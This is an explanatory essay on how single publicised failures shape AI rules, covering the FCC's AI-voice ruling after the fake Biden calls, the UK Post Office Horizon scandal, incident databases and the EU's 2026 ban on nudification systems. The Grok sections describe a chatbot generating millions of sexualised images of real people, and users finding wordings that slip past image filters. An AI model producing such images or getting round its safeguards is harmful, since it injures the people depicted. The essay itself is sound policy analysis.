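# How single, highly publicised failures change what AI rules cover

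## What AI rules cover, and how an event can change it

Each law on artificial intelligence attaches duties to a particular class of systems, uses or events. Such a class is called a regulatory category, and everything a law's categories cover is its scope. No duties apply to a system outside every category, however dangerous it is, so much of the argument over AI regulation is about scope.

Legislators and agencies usually decide what an AI rule covers slowly, through drafts and consultations. Sometimes a failure makes the news before they finish, and they change the rule's scope or settle the same scope sooner. A rule whose timing or scope can be traced to a particular failure is an incident-driven rule. An anticipatory rule is one that lawmakers write before the harm it addresses has occurred.

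### Drawing the line

A rule-maker can define a rule's scope by technology, by use, by user or by the harm done. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 defines it by technology, restricting calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", whatever the call is about. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, enforces the act. EU law on AI mostly defines scope by use, placing heavy duties on programs that rank job applicants and hardly any on programs that rank songs. Several American cities have defined scope by user, forbidding the police and other city departments to use face recognition but letting shops use it.

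The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 is an example of a rule whose scope depends on intended harm. It forbids callers to display a false number only if they mean to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) points out that a doctor can legally display the surgery's number when calling from a personal phone.

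Rules can define what they cover by technology, use, user or harm, and each method has its own weakness. A rule defined by technology tends to be over-inclusive, covering harmless cases along with harmful ones, and becomes outdated as the technology changes. A rule defined by use covers only the uses somebody thought of. A rule defined by user is under-inclusive because it leaves out everyone else who does the same thing. A rule defined by harm often requires the regulator to prove intent or wait for the damage to occur.

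### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the most elaborate set of AI categories now in law, and it sorts systems into tiers. The top tier consists of practices prohibited by Article 5. Nobody may sell or use AI systems in the EU for the purposes listed there, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment.

The next tier is high-risk systems, which are legal, but the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) must manage its risks, check its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Some systems are in this tier because they are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts. Others are there because their use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and much of policing. A lower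 tier carries only transparency duties. People must know when they are talking to a chatbot, and whoever publishes a deepfake must label it. The Act imposes almost no duties for the rest, which is most software.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, do not fit this scheme because they have no single use, so the Act covers them by technology instead. Every provider of such a model has to document it. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), the Act presumes a "systemic risk", and the provider must also test the model for severe risks and report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, for instance a death or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Several laws use a similar computation threshold to single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

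Some of these boundaries are much easier to change than others. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a use to Annex III by itself if the use falls within an area already on the list and neither the European Parliament nor the member states object. Under Article 7, the Commission must consider whether such systems have already caused harm, according to reports or documented allegations. A past failure therefore counts as legal evidence for widening the tier. A new ban needs a full amendment, as in 2026, when the EU added AI systems that "undress" people in pictures to Article 5.

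An event can move a line in four main ways.

| Change | What happens to the scope | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new ban | A lawful practice becomes unlawful | The 2026 amendment to Article 5 of the EU AI Act |
| A new high-risk use | The practice stays lawful but takes on heavy duties | A new entry in Annex III of the EU AI Act |
| A new reporting duty | Companies must tell a regulator about a class of events | The US road-safety regulator's 2021 order on crashes involving automated driving |
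| A new reading of an old word | The text stays the same, and a regulator or court applies it to something new | The FCC's 2024 ruling that AI voices are "artificial" |

The last of these is the quickest, since it needs no new legislation. It is also the smallest, which makes it a convenient example of how hard it can be to tell whether an event changed anything.

### The fake Biden calls

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered the phone and heard a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script. An acquaintance had made the voice with commercial software for $150, according to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), and by 7:12 p.m. a calling company had placed 9,581 calls. Twelve days later, on 2 February, the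 FCC adopted a ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the 1991 Act, so callers need the recipient's prior consent. The ruling took effect when the FCC released it on 8 February.

The FCC had been considering the question for months before the scandal. On 25 October 2023 it published a draft notice of inquiry, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2023), which already stated that the Act's prohibition "encompasses current AI technologies that generate human voices". The commissioners adopted the final notice (2023) on 15 November with that sentence intact. They asked the public, among other things, whether callers might use AI to "disrupt elections" or to mimic public officials. They were more careful about voice cloning, writing that it would "appear to fall" under the Act. On 16 January, the day the period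 for replies closed, 26 state attorneys general asked the FCC to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. Kramer's calls went out five days later.

The ruling (2024), which has the same title as the inquiry, repeats the October sentence almost word for word. The only legal change is that it drops the word "appear". No commenter had opposed the reading. The ruling mentions the New Hampshire calls in a footnote, beside a 2023 news report on scammers who imitate relatives. One commissioner, Geoffrey Starks, discusses the calls at more length in his separate statement.

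The FCC's ruling was a poor fit for the calls, which suggests it was not shaped around them. Kramer's message was a recording, so the word "prerecorded" already covered it. Political calls to landlines are exempt from the consent requirement, and the FCC did not change that exemption. The companies that transmitted the calls relied on it when the League of Women Voters and three voters sued them. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire refused to dismiss the case. The judge did not decide whether the exemption applied, because even an exempt call needs a proper way to opt out, and this one sent people to the private number of a local Democrat who had no part in the scheme. The companies also disputed who had "initiated" the calls, but neither argument concerned whether an AI voice is artificial.

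Kramer's own penalties rested largely on grounds other than the AI ruling. The FCC fined him $6 million under the caller-ID law, which depends on the caller's intent and would also have applied to a human impressionist. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, noted that the FCC's notice of the fine did not conclude that the calls had broken the 1991 Act's rules. A state jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. In the voters' lawsuit, which he did not contest, a magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found him liable under the 1991 Act, but based this on the wording of the statute and did not rely on the AI ruling.

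The publicity also overstated the legal change. The FCC headed its press release "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", but the calls remained legal with consent, as *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, explained the next day.

Courts can also easily reject a new reading of an existing law. In 2025 the US Supreme Court held in the McLaughlin case that district courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 Act (Steptoe, *The Supreme Court Makes Clear That District Courts Are Not Bound*). *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025) predicts challenges to the AI ruling, because it is debatable whether a real person's cloned voice is "artificial". A federal appeals court already rejected the FCC's demand for written consent to automated sales calls in February 2026 (Womble Bond Dickinson,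 *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC's Prior Express Written Consent Requirement*). Another appeals court ruled in July 2026 that text messages are not "telephone calls" for claims under the do-not-call rules, though claims over artificial voices survive (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### Three accounts of how events change policy

Political scientists studied how events change policy, mostly in American cases, long before legislators took up AI. Three of their accounts are still standard, and they disagree about how much of the change the event itself causes.

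In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or signals greater harm to come, concentrates that harm on a place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time. Such an event gives people who have been losing an argument new evidence and an audience, while those who prefer the status quo try to play it down. If the theory is right, attention should jump after the event and new groups should join the debate. It would count against the theory if attention had been rising steadily since well before the event, or if a string of similar disasters left the agenda unchanged.

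Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the size of a disaster was a poor guide to what Congress did. After earthquakes, an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for measures to reduce future damage, and had a programme to offer. Hurricanes had no comparable community, and Congress mostly talked about relief. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a deadlock of more than a decade over liability for spills, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, produced no overhaul on that scale. Two opposing camps were already entrenched, and one of them read the accident as proof that the safety systems had worked. Birkland's later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), adds a case in which Congress responded to a suspected cause that proved wrong. When TWA Flight 800 exploded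 in 1996, many people suspected a bomb, and Congress passed new aviation security measures within months. Investigators later traced the explosion to a fuel tank.

John Kingdon treats the event as closer to an opportunity. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport. Kingdon describes three largely independent streams. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop proposals, often for years and without a particular problem in mind. The third is politics, which includes elections, the national mood and changes of staff. A policy window opens when the three streams meet, and it soon closes. While it is open, anyone with a proposal ready can push it through, so the content of the rule should be older than the event. Kingdon's account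 would struggle to explain a rule whose scope nobody had suggested beforehand. Its weakness is that it is easier to fit to events afterwards than to test in advance, because almost any law has some forerunner and there is almost always some political development to point to.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), study change over decades, while the other two study it over months. They argue that governments cannot attend to everything, so they leave most subjects to small circles of officials, firms and experts who share a favourable view of the subject. Policy hardly changes while that view holds. When it breaks down, critics take the issue to other committees, courts or levels of government, and policy changes quickly. The theory predicts many tiny changes, a few enormous ones and little in between, a pattern that Baumgartner, Jones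 and their colleagues later found in US federal budgets. Policy that kept adjusting in proportion to the problem would count against the theory.

Their best-known case is nuclear power. Press coverage had turned hostile years before the Three Mile Island accident, and opponents had already found new venues for challenging the industry. This fits poorly with the usual account, in which the accident caused the change.

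Kingdon's account fits the robocall ruling best. The interpretation of the Act had already been written, and the attorneys general had asked for it, when a problem appeared on the evening news in an election year. Baumgartner and Jones would count the ruling as a very small change, because the same agency applied the same Act in the way it had said it would. Birkland's account explains the public attention around the ruling better than it explains the ruling's text.

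### A test for cause

An event does not necessarily cause the rules that follow it. The test is whether a rule would have had the same scope at the same time without the event. An event may change only the timing, by bringing forward a rule that was coming anyway, or only the scope, if the rule's date was already fixed.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the event, so judging its effect depends on indirect evidence. The best evidence is a dated draft from before the failure, which suggests that the rule was already planned. Wording that matches a peculiarity of the failure and appears in no earlier draft suggests that the failure shaped the rule. It also helps to know how fast the institution normally works and what comparable governments did without such a scandal. Officials' later statements are weaker evidence, because officials like to take credit for responding quickly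 to a scandal. In a consumer guide that the New Hampshire judge quoted, the FCC says its ruling "followed an investigation" into the fake Biden calls. The chronology is correct, but the guide omits the October 2023 draft.

The evidence is unusually clear that the robocalls did not change the ruling's scope, because the FCC had published the reading nearly three months before the calls and added nothing about elections afterwards. Their effect on its timing is less certain. According to Cooley (2024), another law firm, the FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, announced her proposal only about a week before the ruling's release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) treats the proposal as a response to both the calls and the attorneys general. The calls probably hurried the agency, but with the comments in and no opposition, the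 ruling might have followed within months anyway. Nothing on record shows how much sooner it came because of the calls.

In November 2023, before the New Hampshire affair, the FCC asked whether callers should have to disclose during a call that they were using AI. In August 2024 it proposed specific requirements for AI-generated calls, including disclosure. The National Law Review (2024) presents the proposal as a follow-up to the affair, but the FCC was already considering disclosure, so the affair may not have prompted that requirement.

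## Why one failure becomes a scandal and others do not

The fake Biden calls were easy to notice because thousands of people received them on the same evening. Most failures of automated systems happen out of public view, to people who are not well known, and legislators hear about few of them.

### From harm to an official answer

A failure has to get through several steps before it can affect a rule, and many drop out early. After the harm occurs, someone has to recognise that a machine played a part in it. A job applicant ranked too low by a program gets the same rejection letter as one turned down by a recruiter. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) mentions a sepsis-prediction program that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. Patients whose sepsis it missed could hardly have known that software was involved, and it took independent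 researchers to expose the fault.

The harm also needs a victim whom people can name or picture, and a journalist or court to document it. Other outlets then repeat the story until officials have to respond. A case in Westfield, New Jersey, went through all these steps with little evidence. In October 2023, a high school there learned that AI-generated nude images of female students had been circulating among their classmates. Police investigated but never recovered an image. The girls' parents, however, wrote to other parents, held meetings and published an account of their dealings with the school. The local council then acknowledged the affair, British news outlets reported it, and calls for legislation followed.

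Whether a failure becomes a scandal depends on more than the size of the harm. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a conference panel in Dublin where the privacy strategist Simon MacDougall said that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation", and pointed to timing, public pressure and media reaction. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University spoke of society's "very low tolerance for harm to children", which helps explain Westfield. Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute added that harm from chatbots is hard to spot because it happens in private, one-to-one conversations.

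### Why one case can stand for many

Psychologists have two well-known explanations for the weight that people give to a single case. One has held up much better than the other.

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people said most of them were more common in first place, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. In another experiment, 99 people listened to a list of names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of these participants, 80 wrongly said the list had more names of the sex with the famous people.

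The letter experiment has replicated. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a 2016 repeat with about 2,900 participants, who made the same mistake by a clear margin. Psychologists are less sure of the mechanism. Later research held that how easily examples come to mind matters separately from how many a person recalls. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, can account for all 200 significant findings in favour of that idea. The only registered replication did not support the idea.

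Availability became a standard explanation for mistakes about risk. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people thought that accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, and that homicide was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. The usual explanation, that newspapers cover murders more than suicides, is plausible, but comparing guesses with death statistics cannot establish that newspapers caused the errors.

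The other explanation is the identifiable-victim effect, the supposed tendency to help one particular person more readily than a large number of anonymous ones. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of a little girl and read a short description of her, while others read facts about starvation in Africa. Half of the participants had first read a brief lesson about the bias. Among those who had not, people who read about the girl gave $2.83 on average, and people who read the facts gave $1.17. Among those who had, gifts to the girl were lower, at $1.36, while gifts in response to the facts were about the same, at $1.26.

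Larger studies have not confirmed this. Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with hypothetical donations and found no effect, a result that FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists as a failed replication. An online repeat, with 1,835 Americans, of a similar experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov also found no effect. People may respond less when the money is hypothetical, but a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, which pooled 41 results, had already found only a very weak effect (a correlation of 0.05), and its largest study, with 12,802 participants, found practically none. After correcting for publication bias, Maier and colleagues put the correlation at 0.002.

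It is therefore doubtful that a named victim makes the public care more. Named victims may still matter to scandals because reporters need people to interview, courts need claimants, and legislative committees need witnesses.

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) how alarm about a risk can spread through a whole society. People who know little about the risk take other people's concern as evidence that it is serious. Those who have doubts keep quiet to avoid seeming callous or ignorant. Each expression of alarm makes the risk easier to call to mind, which leads to more alarm. Activists, companies and politicians who understand this process try to set it off, and Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability entrepreneurs".

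Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to an old chemical dump. After residents campaigned in 1978, the government relocated hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the evidence of damage to health was weak. Their theory is hard to test on cases like this because alarm also spreads when a danger is real, so its spread alone does not show whether the public is overreacting or has belatedly noticed something.

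Surveys offer a rough check on whether one failure of an AI system changes public opinion. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, has repeatedly asked US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In late 2017, 63% said yes. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and five days later the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot died in California. The figure rose to 73% in April and was still 71% in January 2019. This is about what the availability theory would predict, although the crashes were too close together to separate their effects. The rise also reversed only part of a recent gain in trust, since 78% of drivers had said they were afraid in early 2017.

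### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The British Post Office scandal is something like a natural experiment on the effect of publicity. A court established the main facts in 2019. In 2024 a television drama presented much the same facts to a far larger audience, and the government's response changed within days.

Around the turn of the century the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from the computer company ICL, later part of Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most of those branches, began to see shortfalls they could not explain. Their contracts made them liable for losses, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them itself for theft and false accounting. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at over 900. Hundreds of sub-postmasters had the same problem, but helpline staff told many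 of them that nobody else was having trouble, and each believed they were the only one.

In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the accounts of seven sub-postmasters. Ten years of campaigning, broadcasts and litigation followed. In December 2019, in a civil case with 555 claimants, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version was "not remotely robust". In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one day, and soon afterwards a public inquiry gained the power to compel witnesses.

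By then victims had been named, a court had issued a detailed judgment and the press had covered the scandal for years, yet most of the convictions still stood. Each person had to appeal separately, and many were too old, too ill or too distrustful of the courts to try. Four years after the judgment, the courts had overturned fewer than 100 convictions. In the Netherlands and Australia, too, people complained for years before the childcare benefits scandal and Robodebt became national news.

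On 1 January 2024 the broadcaster ITV showed the first of four episodes of *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about Alan Bates, who had led the sub-postmasters' campaign. On 10 January the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised a law to clear those convicted. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act received royal assent on 24 May and quashed the convictions it covered all at once, without appeals. By 23 October 2025 the Ministry of Justice had assessed 1,002 cases and identified 611 people whose convictions the Act had quashed, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims and Tackling Violence Against Women* (2026).

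The ITV drama most clearly changed how fast the government acted. Ministers who had left the matter to the courts for four years committed themselves to legislation nine days after the first broadcast. New information cannot explain the timing, because the drama revealed little that the court and the press had not. The proposal had already reached a minister before the first episode, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. On 14 December 2023 the government's own advisory board on Horizon compensation had written to the justice secretary, urging that all the convictions be overturned. The inquiry was also keeping the affair in the news, and a general election was due within about a year.

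The scope of the Act follows the scandal closely. It applies only where the branch was using Horizon, and only to cases that the Post Office or public prosecutors brought. It leaves out prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, convictions that the Court of Appeal had already reviewed, and sub-postmasters convicted on figures from Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program. Lord Beamish, who first exposed the Capture affair, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that there were probably fewer than 30 Capture cases. Ministers had agreed to pay compensation but wanted the body that reviews miscarriages of justice to examine the convictions. The Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal. The convicted person in that case had died, and an elderly widower was waiting for the result.

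### The presumption that computers work

The Horizon prosecutions relied on a rule that every criminal court in England and Wales must presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Expert Witness Institute's notice *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that if the defence can show that the software may have been faulty, the burden shifts to the party relying on the evidence. This was little help to sub-postmasters, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults.

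The rule was about as new as Horizon. It dates from 2000, according to the UK government's *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. Before then, anyone who relied on computer evidence had to show that the system had been working properly. According to Computer Weekly, the Post Office had supported the change.

After the 2019 judgment, the government at first said it had no plans to review the presumption. Peers tried to change it in late 2024 through an amendment to a data bill, as Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reported. On 21 January 2025, a year after the drama, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed limiting any reform to software-generated evidence, including AI output, and excluding material that a device merely records.

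The UK ministry gave two accounts of what had gone wrong. In its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, it said the scandal had proved the presumption flawed. BCS, the British professional body for computing, reported that the ministry also blamed the wrongful convictions on "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", which a change to the presumption would not prevent. The Post Office did withhold evidence, so the second account has some merit. But the presumption made withholding it easier, because a prosecutor did not have to prove anything about the software until a defendant found grounds to challenge it.

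In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti and two veterans of the Horizon campaign, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Beamish, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. It would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that the hardware and software behind their evidence were reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Successive governments had resisted such a change because, they said, nearly every case now involves computers and reform would burden prosecutors. In the same debate Baroness Kidron, another supporter, quoted a Conservative and a Labour minister who had given this warning in almost identical words.

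When the Lords returned to the bill on 10 March 2026, the campaigners thanked the minister for a compromise. They expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases, and to leave the presumption in place. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot complained that this kept "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant could contest a computer's output without access to the system that produced it. The bill became law on 29 April. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the rules on disclosure or expert evidence.

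Parliament cleared hundreds of people within five months of the drama, but more than two years later it had still not removed the presumption that helped to convict them. The 2024 Act dealt with a closed group of people with whom millions of viewers sympathised, and hardly anyone lost by it. Changing the presumption would affect prosecutors in almost every criminal case, and the people it would protect do not yet know they will need protection. These differences have little to do with how much harm is at stake.

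### What incident databases record

No complete record of AI failures exists to show which ones the public never hears about. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest collections, was inspired by aviation, where official investigators examine accidents and publish detailed findings, but the database has no investigators. Volunteers submit news articles, editors check them, and all the articles about one event become a single entry. An incident can be an alleged harm or a near miss.

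On 10 March 2025 the AI Incident Database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, according to Richards and colleagues. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) had counted 2,052 reports in the database's data up to 2022, along with 871 cases in the AIAAIC repository and 430 in a third collection. All three collections relied on media coverage. The number of reports in the database more than doubled in about three years, but this does not mean that AI did twice as much harm. People were using more AI, the media were writing more about it, and volunteers had more time to submit journalists' articles.

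The entries are a poor sample even of what journalists cover. Almost all the reports are in English, and a few people have submitted hundreds each. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this reflects the interests of a small team of editors. The number of reports on an incident also doesn't measure how much attention it received. One prolific contributor told the researchers that the search for more articles ended when further ones added nothing new or time ran out.

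Within those limits, the database gives some idea of which failures draw a response. Richards and colleagues looked at 48 incidents that the editors had tagged as having drawn one. Only five of the tagged reports were official statements that a company had volunteered, although the researchers had expected statements from the companies responsible. Most of the others recorded what victims, campaigners or legislators had done.

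Incidents with no identifiable culprit were more likely to draw these responses. Those in which neither the developer nor the user of the system was known, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with responses. Those in which one company had both built and operated the system made up 45% of all incidents but 33% of those with responses. Richards and colleagues suggest that people press for new laws when they can't hold anybody to account under the old ones. But the number of cases is small, and deepfakes also tend to have recognisable victims and shocking images, so the missing culprit may not be the reason.

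Some harms are never reported as events. If a hiring program wrongly rejects one applicant in fifty, no single rejection is news, and the applicants cannot compare their results. A pricing program that overcharges a million customers by a few pence each may cause a larger loss than a fraud that makes the front page, but no customer has much reason to complain. Slow harms are hard to report because they do not happen on a particular date. Strait told the Dublin panel that gathering enough evidence for action on social media took whistleblowers and leaked internal studies, and that conversations with chatbots will be even harder to study.

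Slow or scattered harms sometimes change the law, but often with the help of a scandal about something else. Lupo attributes the American shift towards safer car design in the late 1960s partly to the 50,000 people a year who were dying on the roads. But tens of thousands had died each year since the 1920s without Congress passing federal safety standards for cars. It passed them in 1966, after Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book accusing car makers of neglecting safety, and after the press revealed that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate him.

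## How a scandal becomes a legal text: Grok and the EU ban on nudification systems

AI tools that undress people in photographs had caused scandals for years before the EU banned them. Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that even children could use them by the time of the ban. In 2023, fake nude pictures of Spanish girls caused an outcry while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The Act it adopted the next year only required people who publish deepfakes to label them. The ban came in 2026, after the chatbot Grok had posted millions of sexualised pictures.

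### The images on X

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and has built it into X, his social network. On 29 December 2025 X began letting users alter photographs by typing a request. SpaceDaily quotes requests such as "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes". Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson estimated in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children over 11 days. It used AI to help sort a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Decoder reported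 in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualised. The sample is large enough that chance hardly affects the CCDH's total, which depends far more on what the group counted as sexualised.

The CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images of children is less certain, because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. The CCDH counted sexualised images that appeared to show children. Not all of those would meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, although Vergnolle (2026) calls them all that in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

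X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on the 14th, according to Newswav. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) reports that by then Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, had called the affair disgusting, and Indonesia and Malaysia had announced blocks on Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

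### A law that was already open

Only the Commission can formally propose EU laws, and a new one usually takes years. But on 19 November 2025, almost six weeks before the flood of images began, the Commission had already proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and national governments could add a ban on nudification to the proposal, which did not contain one.

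Lawmakers also had a deadline unrelated to Grok. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and lawmakers who wanted to postpone them had to finish before then. Both Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, said they intended to finish in time, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).

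Politicians had proposed action against these apps before the scandal. In November 2025, the European Parliament called for urgent action on AI "nudity apps" in a non-binding resolution on protecting minors online. In December, days before the new feature appeared on X, the British government announced plans to outlaw nudification tools.

The ban also had determined supporters. Köver traces it to an initiative by MEPs, and Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who steered the bill through Parliament and himself Irish. Ireland was among the governments that pressed for the ban in the Council. All the elements of Kingdon's policy window were present, including a bill to which supporters could attach the proposal.

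Parliament and the Council settled their negotiating positions in March 2026 and reached a provisional agreement on 7 May (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, 2026). On 16 June Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act* press release). MEPs were voting on the whole package, so the abstentions are weak evidence of what they thought of the ban. The Council approved the law on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026). The EU published it on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it entered into force three days later, less than a week before the August deadline. Companies had until 2 December to comply with the ban.

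### What Article 5 now prohibits

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5. The first bans AI systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The second bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material, as EU criminal law defines it, and consent is no defence. Both apply to companies that put a system on the market and to those who use one.

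A provider breaks the rule if it offers a system made to produce the forbidden output. It also breaks the rule if it offers a system made for something else, but the forbidden output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that a user can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Providers may therefore sell a general image generator that can produce such pictures, as long as they take proper steps to prevent this.

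The rule for users is narrower. It applies only to deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system under their own authority, and only if they intend to produce the forbidden material. The definition excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the ban on use probably does not cover a pupil who uses an app at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image. The ban on supply still applies to the app, and criminal law may apply to the pupil.

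Much of what Grok produced may also be outside the ban. The regulation opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose and help courts interpret it. Recital 12 excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people that show no intimate parts and no sexually explicit activity. Requests to put a woman in a bikini, which were typical on X, would usually produce pictures of this kind. The published totals do not separate these pictures from nude ones, so it is unclear how many of Grok's pictures the ban would have covered.

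### Three systems under the new rule

A website that exists to undress people in uploaded photographs falls under the ban because of its purpose alone, and filtering out some requests would not exempt it. Its only real defence is consent. Recital 12 calls for a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person in the picture, and a box ticked by the uploader is poor evidence of that.

A general image model with filters, such as OpenAI's or Google's, is harder to judge. Suppose it refuses to make nude pictures of real people, but users discover a wording that gets past the filter. Köver notes that people can get around the existing filters in practice. One such discovery does not make the system illegal. According to recital 12, the provider's measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also correct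 misuse that it observes or that others report, so leaving a well-known trick working for months would put it in a weak position. Grok would probably have failed this test in the first days of January 2026 for any nude pictures it made in response to a plain request.

The hardest case is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers set during its training so that anyone can run and alter it. If a user retrains an open-weight image model to remove its safeguards, the altered system counts as a new one and the user is liable for it, Köver explains. A user who puts it on a website for undressing people becomes the provider of a dedicated nudification system, but the Act probably does not apply if the user keeps it at home for private purposes.

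The original developer's position depends on how much work the alteration took. Retraining a model on thousands of pictures is presumably a "significant technical modification", but the regulation does not define the term. If the user only has to download a small add-on that someone else made, the developer may have to show that its own safeguards were reasonable. A developer that published only the model could also argue that the ban does not apply, because the ban covers AI systems and the Act treats a model as a component of a system.

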